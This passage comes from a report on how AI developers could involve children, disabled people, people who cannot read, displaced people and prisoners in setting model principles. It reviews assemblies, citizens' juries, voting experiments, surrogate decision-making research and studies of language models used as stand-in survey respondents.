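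These teenagers used AI to research, study, budget and answer questions their parents and teachers could not, such as where to find scholarships. Many were reluctant users. One had largely stopped because of what she valued in art and humanity. Two survey respondents used no AI tools, one because she feared losing marks on coursework and the other because of the water data centres consume. Another teenager said people turn to AI when doctors are hard to reach, and blamed an economy and society that had failed younger generations.

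Children's Law Centre calls this a small sample, and it can't show how common any of these views are. But a company that interviewed only its own users would have missed the two participants who had given up AI or avoided it. The response also records where its participants disagreed, while the Boston students had to settle their disagreements in a single text.

### Selection and drafting compared

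| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Preparation | Who wrote the text | Use for a model's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly | 35, aged 7–17 | Random draw from 510 applicants | Two weekends of games, talks and role-play, with local research between them | Children proposed, adults condensed, children revised | None on AI; the method is useful |
| Scottish schools, first stage | 87, aged 7–11 | Whole classes in four schools; adults chose 13 Investigators | Several months of activities with AI researchers | Adults, with many quotations | Some, on fairness, privacy and safety |
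| Boston | 98, mostly older high-school students | School leaders handpicked them | Proposals in advance, then a weekend of testimony and debate | Students | A few rules; most bind schools |
| Northern Ireland | A small group, mostly aged 14–17 | Members and contacts of a youth panel | Discussion of the strategy's themes | Adults, with many quotations | Some, mainly on when to avoid AI |
| MyData | 7, aged 7–10 | Children at a conference workshop | One workshop | Children drew posters; adults wrote the report | Direct, but from very few children |

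None of these groups was a random sample of children. The Irish draw was formally the closest to one, but the Scottish method may have reached more ordinary children, because a whole class includes those who would never have applied. But classmates share a teacher and a neighbourhood. If their similarity is 0.05, the same invented figure used for prisons, the formula for clustered samples implies that 87 children in four schools provide about as much information as 43 chosen independently. An AI company could combine the two approaches by drawing schools at random and then inviting whole classes, with each family free to refuse.

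Handpicking is the selection method most likely to distort the result. A school leader who chooses one or two students to represent a state will probably choose confident students who do well in class, and they have good reason to support a ban on AI-written essays. A student who finds writing very hard might have argued for more help from AI. The Boston bill does allow AI use under the formal support plans that American schools write for disabled students, but not every struggling student has one.

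### From a child's remark to a principle

Most of what these children asked for would not fit in a model's constitution, because it concerns what adults should do, such as teaching AI literacy in schools and funding the lessons. But the Irish organisers found that members kept returning to certain values, and listed these as key messages, separate from the calls to action. A company could separate them the same way, sending the values to the people who write the model's principles and the practical demands to whoever can meet them.

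In the form that Huang and colleagues used for the public's principles, the MyData children's wish for an assistant that makes them think might become:

*When a child asks for help with schoolwork, choose the response that helps her work out the answer instead of simply giving it to her.*

The draft adds the words "with schoolwork" because without them the principle would apply to the Northern Irish teenager looking for scholarships, who needed a list of scholarships rather than a lesson in how to find them. The draft leaves out the children's wish for an assistant that appears only when needed, since that depends more on the product's design than on its replies. It also can't reproduce the Boston students' compromise, because a chatbot usually doesn't know what grade a student is in or what her teacher has allowed.

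The Stirling child's point about the playground is harder to convert. One attempt would be:

*Choose the response that does not favour a group merely because more is known about it.*

This keeps the concern about fairness but makes the child's clear observation vague. The child had described how a system's own decisions could make an imbalance worse, and had complained that younger children could not object. The best response is to check who is in the data and give people a way to appeal, which engineers have to do. A sentence in a constitution might even make the company think it had dealt with the problem.

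The Boston rule on emotional support is closer to a chatbot's daily work:

*If a student seems to be in crisis, choose the response that urges her to contact a trusted adult and does not try to take that adult's place.*

The main thing lost in the draft is the alert. A model can send one only if its software allows it, which is why moderators in 2023 deleted a statement about reporting crimes. A school could build an alert into its software, and the principle could then specify when the model should use it. The draft also applies only to a crisis, while the rule NPR describes covers any need for emotional support. The students did not choose this narrower wording, though it may be better. It would protect a girl who only wants to talk about being gay, which is what the losing side cared about.

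A developer can reduce these losses by showing the drafts to the children who inspired them. The phrase "choose the response that" will mean little to a nine-year-old, so it would be better to show her two answers to the same question, one that follows the draft and one that doesn't, and ask which is closer to what she meant.

### What children can do at different ages

None of these exercises gave children of different ages the same task and compared the results. The published quotations are the only direct evidence of how the children reasoned, and adults chose which ones to publish.

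The youngest children mostly reported what they had learned or experienced. A seven-year-old in the Irish assembly described videos about cutting down forests and overfishing, which shows that she followed the lesson but not that she weighed it. But an eight-year-old in Shetland said that companies try to make children spend money online and that this isn't safe for those who don't know about it. Young children may contribute most when they talk about things that have happened to them.

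Children of about 9 to 11 could explain causes and spot unfairness in a new case. An 11-year-old in Ireland explained that an invasive water fern uses up oxygen and blocks sunlight, and that people sometimes bring in such species by accident. A nine-year-old in Shetland wondered whether her phone would still recognise her face when she was older. The Investigators asked the Turing researchers whether facial recognition could tell identical twins apart. The researchers thought the children grasped prediction and classification quickly, but adults had chosen these children partly for their enthusiasm. Children's Parliament also stresses that the subject takes a lot of time.

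The Boston students bargained, considered costs and found contradictions in their own bill. That fits Icenogle and colleagues' finding that calm reasoning matures at about 16. But school leaders had selected these students, so they show what able 16- and 17-year-olds can do, not what most can. Comparing an ordinary high-school class with an ordinary adult mini-public would be fairer.

It makes sense for an AI developer to vary the task by age. Sixteen-year-olds could rank chatbot responses exactly as OpenAI's participants did. Ten-year-olds could discuss a few concrete cases after some preparation, and seven-year-olds could draw an assistant and talk about what it should and shouldn't do. The three groups' answers would be hard to combine into one score, and they would go out of date. A ten-year-old in Stirling said children should have their say every year, or more often, because children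 change so quickly.

### How far adults shaped the answers

The organisers in both Ireland and Scotland began by teaching children about their rights. One of the Irish assembly's six key messages was that adults must include children in decisions about biodiversity. The Scottish Investigators put children's rights, safety and participation in the making of AI among the most urgent issues on a drawing of a thermometer. The children may well have believed that taking part matters, but the lessons probably made them more likely to mention it.

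MyData's account raises a similar doubt. MyData reports that the children kept returning to "themes central to MyData", including transparency about data and control over technology. Parents at the workshop wondered whether the children had already been conditioned to accept AI as inevitable. When children consulted by a campaigning organisation support its campaign, some of the agreement probably comes from how adults asked the questions or chose what to report.

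The tone of a briefing matters too. The Irish organisers knew that many children were anxious about the environment, so they focused on solutions where they could. That was kind, and it didn't stop members from calling for tough penalties on businesses that repeatedly break the rules. But in an exercise on AI, the same approach could steer children away from the legitimate answer that a company should not build a product at all. The Northern Irish teenager who wished AI didn't exist might have found it harder to say so at an event about improving it.

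The adults do not seem to have controlled everything. In Glasgow a nine-year-old thought neither the police nor the military should use AI, while a ten-year-old in Stirling thought AI could recognise criminals if people trained it to ignore everyone else. The Boston students discarded the parental veto and argued in public about privacy. Coaching does not easily explain these disagreements, unless different adults coached the children differently.

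Adults' answers also depend on what organisers tell them, and nobody expects a citizens' jury to reason without information. The practical test is whether a different but equally fair briefing would have changed the answers. A company could try this with 20 randomly chosen school classes of 25 children. Half would have a lesson on children's rights before judging a set of chatbot responses. The other half would have the same lesson an hour later, after judging the responses, so no child would miss it. If children in the same class are about as alike as in the earlier calculation, the company could distinguish an effect of the lesson larger than about 13 percentage points from chance.

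## How have disabled people, people who cannot read and displaced people been included?

Ireland's assembly taught children about overfishing with a game that required no reading. Seven years earlier, organisers in northern Ghana also had to teach without relying on reading, because many of the adults involved had never been to school. Their exercise was about farming and sanitation, but an AI company could copy most of the method.

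### A Deliberative Poll without reading

In the city of Tamale, 208 people spent two days in January 2015 discussing water, sanitation, hygiene and food. The organisers chose households at random across the metropolitan area, so nobody needed an internet connection or a place on a panel. According to Chen's *How deliberative designs empower citizens' voices* (2020), 28 percent of the participants had never attended school and only 4 percent had a degree.

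Nearly a third of participants could not read, so the organisers replaced the usual briefing booklet with a 21-minute video. Officials and academics spoke in it, as did a toilet attendant, a water seller and a car-wash operator who recycled water. A narrator then summarised arguments for and against the proposals. In the small groups, moderators called people "brother" or "sister" and asked for opposing ideas when everyone praised a proposal.

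Some proposals involved a choice between two dangers. Farmers in Tamale sometimes water vegetables with wastewater from toilets, which can spread cholera, but a ban could leave people with less to eat. One participant blamed the practice for cholera outbreaks, while another said that people ate these vegetables all the time without harm and that they were cheaper. By the end, participants' average rating of the importance of farming with clean water had risen from 9.0 to 9.5 out of 10. Participants also suggested ideas of their own. When they considered loans for mothers, some worried that borrowers would run away with the money, and suggested local savings centres where people would deposit their own money.

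Chen's detailed figures come from two of the 15 small groups, chosen at random. Coders classified the two groups' 422 contributions by hand. Participants gave a reason for 90 percent of their opinions. In more than a third of those cases, they also named an assumption or a condition, or suggested a change. One person thought that keeping animals at home would bring benefits only if agricultural officers showed people how to do it.

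The standard for what counted as a reason was fairly low. Saying that a family could sell some of its produce counted as a reason for backyard farming. Participants mostly explained their own views, and only 38 of the 422 contributions responded to another person's opinion or question. The percentages also combine people who could read with people who couldn't, and no group received a written briefing for comparison. Two successive leaders of the city assembly said they would act on the results, but Chen couldn't check whether they did without access to the assembly's policy documents.

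People in Tamale knew a lot about toilets and vegetables, but many people who cannot read will know much less about chatbots. An organiser could play a recording of a question and two answers, then ask which answer is better and why. OpenAI's participants made the same kind of judgement by reading.

### Testing which voting rules seem fair

An early project on AI itself, Inclusive.AI, recruited people with visual impairments and people in Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. It was one of the ten projects in OpenAI's grant programme, which Ganguly and Moats (2024) review in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*. The team was partly responding to a dispute over Be My AI, a tool that describes photographs to blind people. Its makers had stopped it from describing the people in photographs for privacy reasons, and many blind users were angry that they had not been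 asked.

*Inclusive.AI*, by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, describes randomised online experiments with 183 participants. Participants first saw an image that OpenAI's DALL·E had produced for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". They talked about stereotypes with a chatbot, and could then discuss them with one another in an online forum. Finally, they voted on what the image generator should do when a prompt doesn't specify what people look like. The options were to leave the generator unchanged, have it use additional information about the user, have it track and apply the user's preferences, or let users add tags to their requests.

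The researchers varied how votes were counted and who held the voting power. Everyone had tokens to divide among the four options. Under the simpler method, which the team called ranked voting, an option's support was proportional to the tokens people put on it. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes for an option equalled the square root of the tokens they put on it, so one token gave one vote, four gave two and 100 gave ten. Everyone had the same number of tokens in half of the groups, while in the other half a fifth of the participants held 80 percent of them, to imitate the power of early adopters. A separate group of 44 to 47 people used each of the four combinations of voting method and token distribution.

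Suppose 20 early adopters have 400 tokens each and 80 other people have 25 each. The early adopters all back one option and everyone else backs another. If each token is a vote, the early adopters win by 8,000 to 2,000. Under quadratic voting, each early adopter has 20 votes and each of the others has five, so the two sides tie at 400 votes each. Quadratic voting therefore reduces the early adopters' advantage but doesn't remove it, because 20 people still have as many votes as the other 80.

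Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than ranked voting, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Those who had both quadratic voting and equal tokens were especially likely to feel that the method included their voice. Equal tokens also made people much less worried about an unexpected outcome. But participants rated quadratic voting lower on questions about participation and civil liberties. Sharma and colleagues tested dozens of relationships, so a few probably reached statistical significance by chance. They report in the text that ratings of order and decisiveness improved, but the published coefficients are negative, so those results are hard to use.

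The voting method also had some effect on the choices. In the first round, which had 102 participants, the average participant gave about 15 percent of their tokens to the use of additional information about the user when voting was quadratic, and 27 percent when it was ranked. Tracking preferences had the highest average share in all four groups.

Quadratic voting is supposed to help minorities because people can save tokens on questions they care little about and spend them on one they care about more. A blind voter might ignore a question about humour and spend all their tokens on one about photo descriptions. This experiment put only one question to the vote, so participants had nothing to save tokens for. It is better evidence of how people feel about quadratic voting than of whether it protects a minority.

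The sample was also unusual, since nearly three-quarters of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and just over half used an AI assistant almost every day. Participants in the Global South tended to accept a compromise between typical and varied images, while the Americans wanted the AI to be accurate or open about its errors. But the Americans seem to have been the participants with visual impairments, so the comparison can't separate the effect of nationality from that of disability.

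Sharma, Potter and colleagues repeated the four-group design in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2025), using a chatbot's summary of a 2020 US presidential debate. Quadratic voting and equal tokens again reduced worries about unexpected outcomes. But the combination of the two, which had done best in the first study, had the lowest average rating of the four (3.89 out of 5), while quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest (4.17). All 114 participants were American adults who already used generative AI, so the second study can't show whether the original findings hold for blind people or for anyone in the Global South.

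### From a conversation to 38 rules

Inclusive.AI ended with a choice among four options. In *STELA*, another early project, researchers at Google DeepMind used discussion to write a whole set of rules (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans between December 2022 and March 2023. Twelve took part as women, 12 as Southeast Asians, 11 as African Americans and nine as Latinas or Latinos. All had to speak fluent English. Each received $150 and went by two letters instead of a name in the sessions.

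For each group, experts listed common forms of hostile or demeaning language. The researchers had one chatbot use these forms to provoke another into questionable replies, and selected borderline examples. Participants rated how appropriate each reply was, discussed their reasons, and rated the reply again in private.

In one example, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot first answered that he was likely eligible, then that his five years in the software industry meant he was no longer underprivileged. One participant thought it should have said it couldn't judge and referred him to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer might discourage people from applying to university at all.

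Two researchers turned the participants' objections into rules. For example, when someone complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Experts compared the wording with the participants' original comments, but the participants did not write the rules or have to agree on them.

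Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules, and the rules developers wrote for three models, into ten categories. A rule could belong to more than one category. The table shows the categories with the clearest differences, as percentages of all classifications in each set of rules.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30 | 38 | 73 | 11 |
| Impartiality | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
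| Helpfulness | 5 | 17 | 7 | 19 |
| Humility | 5 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Respect for rights | 11 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The participants wanted a chatbot that admits uncertainty, cites its sources and gives context. When a chatbot attributed Black Americans' under-representation in technology to their lack of access to computers, one participant objected that it had left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. A developer's rule against insults would not catch that omission, because the answer was polite and partly correct.

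Some of the differences may come from the method. The researchers had left out the most toxic examples, which gave participants less reason to ask for rules against harm. Nearly all the examples concerned identity, so impartiality was bound to come up. Rights were absent partly because a rule against racial prejudice was counted as impartiality, although freedom from discrimination is also a right. No focus group of white men discussed the same examples, so nobody knows how much of the result is specific to these communities. Bergman and colleagues present their rules as incomplete and leave open whether such rules reduce harm better than a developer's.

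Later projects have developed the approach. *CALMA* (2025), a proof of concept with two populations, tries to reduce researchers' influence by drawing the criteria for judging a model from a community's own dialogue. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), participants from five African communities each judged 40 AI-generated stories about their own culture, then discussed their judgements in 15 focus groups. The first of each community's three sessions covered stories on which people mostly agreed, to give them a shared vocabulary for the harder cases. The researchers recruited through personal and professional networks, so people outside those networks were probably missing.

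The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* lets any group write a constitution for an open-source model and then train the model without a developer's permission. A disability organisation could make a model for its members this way, but doing so would not change the chatbots that most disabled people already use.

### Juries of people with learning disabilities

None of these AI projects set out to recruit people with an intellectual disability (usually called a learning disability in Britain). Two British citizens' juries have shown that some of them can deliberate on abstract subjects. The first, in Scotland, had nine members aged 16 to 66 and made ten recommendations on health research. The members had development days to practise listening and asking questions. According to the Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, they could also use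 Talking Mats, in which people arrange picture symbols to express a view.

The second jury considered whether people with learning disabilities should review research papers before a journal publishes them. Henderson, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive peer review*, recruited 16 adults with mild to moderate disabilities, who met online for 14 hours over seven weeks. The jurors spent the first two sessions learning how research works. In the next four, expert witnesses spoke for 20 minutes each, and the jurors prepared questions in small groups with a facilitator. In the last session they agreed on recommendations, which the team summarised with pictures and sent back to the jurors for correction.

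The jurors wanted groups instead of individuals to review papers, in conversation with the papers' authors, and some doubted that reviewing was worth the effort. One juror reflected on how his own wish for independence might differ from the wishes of a witness's daughter, who had profound disabilities. Peer review is about as remote from daily life as a chatbot's rulebook, so people like these jurors could probably discuss AI too.

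Easy-read text, a standard adaptation, uses short sentences and pictures. Research Voices' *Our Ideas for Change*, the Scottish jury's own report, is written this way, with sentences such as "The youngest was 16". But one juror in the second exercise said he wasn't bothered about easy read, and the group moved towards asking for video and audio. An organiser should therefore ask participants which format they want before paying to convert everything into a single format.

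Nobody has measured how much each adaptation contributed. Henderson and colleagues judged the method from recordings, field notes and jurors' comments, and had no comparison group. Some jurors wanted still more time, and few posted in the Facebook group that the team set up for discussion between sessions. The participants were mostly experienced campaigners with good verbal skills whom the researchers already knew, so the jury provides little evidence about people with more severe disabilities.

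When several jurors shared a screen with their support workers, the researchers could not always tell whose voice they were hearing. In an exercise on AI, researchers might then record a support worker's view as a disabled person's. Giving each juror a separate device would help, as would asking support workers to say when they are speaking for themselves.

### Two and a half hours for people with dementia

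A jury lasting several days would exhaust many people with dementia. Keogh, Carney and O'Shea (2021) used a shorter format in Ireland, called a policy café, which they describe in *Innovative methods for involving people with dementia and carers*. Ten people with dementia met in a hotel they already knew and sat at two tables of five, one discussing home care and the other diagnosis. A facilitator at each table prompted people and helped them record their ideas. The event lasted two and a half hours with a break, about as long as participants said they could concentrate.

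Everyone wrote their own priorities on cards and put them in a bowl, and the group then sorted the cards into themes. This meant that no note-taker could rephrase an idea or leave it out. An artist drew the discussion as it happened, so people could look at the wall to see what the group had covered. The organisers also replaced the tablecloths because some participants found the pattern disturbing.

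After the main discussion, the tables swapped subjects to review each other's priorities, but this didn't work as planned because people wanted to discuss the new subject from the start and some ran out of time. Of the nine people who answered feedback questions, eight found the event useful for getting their views across and seven thought they had enough time to join in. These numbers are very small, and an advocacy organisation had helped to choose participants who could manage the whole event. The café is a good model for people with a diagnosis who can still follow a conversation, and who can often consent with support, but it offers little guidance for later stages of the disease.

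A company could hold a similar event about a care-home chatbot, with one question per session, such as whether the chatbot should correct a resident who thinks her late husband is still alive. A facilitator could play two answers, one that gently corrects her and one that asks her about him, and participants could put their reasons in the bowl.

Organisers of public consultations on technology don't always make the effort to include disabled people. *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*, a 2026 report on a German citizens' jury, describes recruiting through Facebook, Instagram and flyers with a QR code. The application page asked whether people had a stable internet connection, a camera, a microphone and a large enough screen. Meeting online made it easier for people with jobs or caring duties to attend. But people with dementia, whose movements the technology would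 track, would find it much harder than most to join the jury this way.

### Interpreters and displaced people

Many refugees can read, write and argue in a language that the organisers do not speak. The city of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg sent 10,000 translated invitations to a citizens' assembly, and also translated the website and publicity. DemocracyNext's *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (2026) reports that professionals at the assembly interpreted from Luxembourgish into French, and one member's partner then interpreted from French into Turkish.

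Having a woman's partner interpret for her costs nothing and may make her more comfortable if she is nervous. But he may soften what she says, and she may not want to disagree with him in front of strangers. An organiser could let people bring someone they trust and also provide an independent interpreter, particularly for questions such as whether a chatbot should advise a woman about leaving her husband.

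The evidence on how well interpreting works comes mainly from participants' own accounts. *Bridging voices* is based on observations of seven Dutch mini-publics and 21 interviews with native speakers, non-native speakers and interpreters. For *Exploring the (e)quality of a multilingual citizens' assembly*, Verhasselt (2026) surveyed and interviewed members of a Luxembourg assembly that used three official languages without language support. Neither study randomly assigned groups to have interpreters or not, so they cannot show how much interpreting changes who speaks or what a group decides.

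Invitations would be easier to test. The New Berliners' Jury on climate invited people who had moved to Berlin since 2015, focusing at first on Arabic and Farsi speakers. *Climate jury with immigrants* says the organisers wanted to know whether people are more willing to join when addressed in their own language. A city could test this by writing to a random half of recipients in German and to the other half in their own language. If 2 percent replied to the first version and 3 percent to the second (invented figures), about 3,800 letters of each would normally be enough to detect the difference, and Esch's mailing was larger than that.

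In Slovenia, organisers also paid attention to who led the discussion. The Peace Institute (2025) describes two citizens' assemblies attended mostly by migrants, with some officials, charity workers and other residents. The moderator, Aigul Hakimova, came from Kyrgyzstan, had lived in Ljubljana for 24 years and had long campaigned with migrants. Participants may speak more openly to someone like her, but she may also attract people who share her politics. An AI company would have to weigh that risk against the risk that participants would not trust a neutral moderator.

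AI has lowered the language barrier, as Anthropic's multilingual interviews with its users showed. Similar interviews could run on a few shared phones in a refugee camp, but no AI developer seems to have published an evaluation of doing this.

### People without legal status

Taking part could help the authorities find undocumented people. There seems to be no published evaluation of a deliberative exercise designed for them, on AI or any other subject. Some may have joined broader migrant assemblies without revealing their status, and organisers had good reason not to ask.

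Mini-publics often publish their members' names to show that real citizens took part. This is normally good practice, but it can harm some displaced people. European Alternatives (2023), for example, included a list of participants in its report on a 2022 assembly that had a working group on immigrants and refugees. Such a list may suit recognised refugees and established residents, but an undocumented person could not safely appear on it.

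The anonymity in the AI projects would also be too weak for people hiding from the state. STELA's participants used two letters instead of a name, but the moderator could see their faces on video. Inclusive.AI identified voters by a blockchain address, but the voters signed up by email. Both teams designed the anonymity for participants who weren't hiding from the state, and neither tested whether it made people more candid.

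A safer exercise would begin with an organisation that undocumented people already trust, such as a free clinic or a legal advice centre. Its staff could invite people by word of mouth, pay them in cash, and pass on the answers without names, recordings or contact details. The developer could not then ask follow-up questions or check who took part, so it would have to rely on the organisation's assurance that the participants were real.

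The questions should concern an imaginary person. For example, participants could discuss what a benefits office's chatbot should do when a mother asks whether her child can see a doctor and mentions that the family has no papers. They would know better than most people whether a warning that the chat is recorded would protect her or frighten her away from the doctor.

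## Can parents, advocates or language models speak for those who are not asked?

A proxy answers for someone who has not been asked. A clinic that passes on its undocumented patients' answers is not a proxy, because the patients decided what to say.

Infants, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born can only be heard through a proxy. Teenagers and prisoners can speak for themselves, so organisers use proxies for them only because it saves money, time or a negotiation with a prison. This can be reasonable, since nobody should ask a real ten-year-old to try to get a chatbot to discuss self-harm. A company can check a proxy for teenagers or prisoners by asking some of them the same questions, but it can't do that for infants or future people.

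### What she would choose, or what is good for her

A proxy can follow either of two standards. Under substituted judgement, the proxy tries to make the decision the person would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy does what is good for the person, even if she would have chosen differently. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains that American surrogates, usually relatives, are supposed to use substituted judgement. The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales uses best interests for care decisions, but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes.

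Suppose a care home is deciding how its chatbot should talk to residents with advanced dementia. One resident always told her daughters never to lie to her, however bad the news. Every evening she asks when her husband will be home. He died nine years ago, and whenever someone tells her so, she grieves as if she were hearing it for the first time. Substituted judgement suggests the chatbot should tell her the truth, while the best-interests standard suggests it should ask her about him instead.

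Her daughters could know her perfectly and still give the company opposite answers. Philosophers disagree too. Ronald Dworkin thought a person's earlier, competent wishes should prevail, and Rebecca Dresser replied that they should not bind someone who has changed so much.

In practice, many proxies decide by best interests regardless of the rules. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. A company that asks relatives how a chatbot should behave therefore needs to tell them which standard to use. For infants and future people, only the best-interests standard gives much guidance, unless one tries, as Yudkowsky did, to work out what an infant would want with more knowledge.

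### How often relatives guess right

Researchers have tested substituted judgement mostly on medical treatment. They ask a patient what she would want in an imaginary situation, such as a coma, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues report that across 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed.

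Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that ignored everything about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These were mostly easier scenarios, so both figures are above 68 percent. Relatives did no better than the rule, but it worked only because pollsters had already asked many people what they would want.

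Later research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which people imagined having dementia or another cognitive impairment. The median rate of agreement between these people and their surrogates was 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from earlier discussions of treatment, but two studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found that surrogates did better after discussing the patient's preferences or listening to her talk about her values.

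Proxies also tend to be overconfident. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland who predicted their partner's end-of-life wishes. More than 80 percent thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. On average, they predicted the partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for only 5.1 of 11 preferences, but they correctly predicted whether the partner considered a preference important at all for 8.6.

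There seems to be no comparable study of people's views on AI. If the Swiss pattern holds for AI, a husband could probably say that his wife would care about privacy, but not whether she would give up some privacy for a chatbot that alerts staff when she falls. Rules for a model often depend on that kind of trade-off. Someone recently diagnosed with dementia can still answer the question herself, and a care home could record her answer for later.

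### Parents' answers and children's answers

Studies of children's health often give a child and a parent the same questionnaire about daily life. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* compared the answers of 105 children with HIV at a clinic in Nepal with those of their parents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.61 on physical health but only 0.19 on social life and 0.17 on school, and neither of the last two differed reliably from zero.

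According to *Sleep Problems and Quality of Life in Children with Epilepsy*, parents of healthy children tend to rate their children's quality of life higher than the children do, while parents of chronically ill children tend to rate it lower. Parents are usually better at reporting behaviour than feelings. In that study's epilepsy group, the parents' average score was close to the children's, but the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, so the similar averages did not make the parents good proxies.

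Parents are also needed as proxies less often than many people assume. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a review, concludes that children as young as five can report reliably on their own quality of life if the questionnaire suits their age. Saying whether something hurts is easier than saying what a chatbot should do, so the minimum age for questions about AI is probably higher, but the Irish and Scottish projects successfully involved seven-year-olds.

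This evidence concerns health and applies to AI only by analogy. A parent can see how long her son spends with a chatbot but may not know what he tells it. Parents' answers are therefore likely to be least accurate on the subjects where a chatbot's rules matter most to a teenager, such as secrets. Parents have a legitimate interest of their own in those rules, and a company should record their answers as parents' views.

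When a child cannot answer in any form, *Beyond benchmarks* recommends asking several people who see her in different settings, and asking only about what they can observe. For example, a teacher and a father could each say whether she turns away when a tablet speaks to her, without having to guess what she thinks of it.

### Commissioners, ombudsmen and guardians

Some proxies are public officials. Norway created the first national ombudsman for children in 1981, and many countries have copied it. In England, the government appoints a Children's Commissioner for a single six-year term. The law requires her to involve children in her work and to report to Parliament. Children can contradict her but have no power to dismiss her. In 2021 her office ran a survey of children that drew more than half a million replies.

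Prisoners have official and unofficial advocates. Michigan's corrections ombudsman investigates prisoners' complaints and answers to the state legislature. Charities such as Citizens for Prison Reform answer to their boards and donors. These advocates may know prisons very well, but prisoners did not choose them and can't replace them. By contrast, prisoners vote for the parties on the councils that User Voice runs in English prisons, so a party that ignores them can lose its seats.

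Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The Welsh government appoints the commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. Those bodies must publish a response but can refuse to comply. Such offices depend on the support of people alive now. Israel let its parliamentary commission for future generations lapse after one term, and Hungary merged its independent commissioner into the general ombudsman's office in 2012.

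People living in 2150 cannot tell a commissioner today that he has misjudged them, which is a much deeper problem than his weak power to make recommendations. If he argues for protecting a particular way of life, he may only be expressing the tastes of his own time. He has a stronger case when he argues for keeping decisions reversible, for instance by opposing an AI rule that later users could not change, because people with very different values would all have some use for the option to change it.

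### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships and support, avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults, and set clear expectations.

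OpenAI wrote these principles and previewed them with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. OpenAI does not mention consulting any teenagers. It may have done so, but a company announcing rules for teenagers would have good reason to say so.

Putting safety ahead of other goals is close to a pure best-interests standard. That is easy to defend for a 13-year-old in crisis, and the students in Boston chose a similar rule for school chatbots. How much power to give parents is harder to settle. OpenAI lets parents set quiet hours and notifies them of certain dangers, such as possible self-harm. Before it introduced parental controls, OpenAI asked members of its expert council which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager is in distress. Teenagers would know better than the council which notifications would make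 them stop confiding in the chatbot.

Young people have since had some part in OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that the company works "closely with teens" but does not explain how it chose them or what they changed. Youth representatives also attended a meeting that OpenAI and the APA held in 2026, according to *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), and the two organisations plan to convene teenagers, families and clinicians. The principles were already in use by then, and that August OpenAI built a separate product on them, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

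Adult advocates have tried to hold OpenAI to account. In *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*, So (2026) reported that Meetali Jain, who directs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, said OpenAI could not be held to its word if it policed itself. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for families, examined the product through a teenager's account and asked when a "personal" chatbot starts pretending to be a person. OpenAI lists Common Sense Media among the organisations it works with, which may get the group a hearing but also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

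### A language model in the participant's place

The newest proxy is a language model. In a practice called silicon sampling, a researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 34-year-old Black woman in Ohio who left school at 18, and the model answers a survey as that person. Repeating this with other descriptions produces a simulated sample in minutes.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. For several groups, particularly non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. For example,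 when GPT-4 was asked to respond as a person with impaired vision to a question about immigration, its answer mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues call this problem misportrayal and attribute it to the training data. Online text seldom records who wrote it, and text that names a group may well have been written by an outsider. The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. For example, a hundred GPT-4 answers typically covered only three of five possible positions. Giving the model a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often reduced misportrayal but did not eliminate it.

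Newer models still have related problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people who fit the same description. On American social attitudes, the best model only equalled the table, at 59 percent correct. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table was right 39 percent of the time and the models between 17 and 28 percent.

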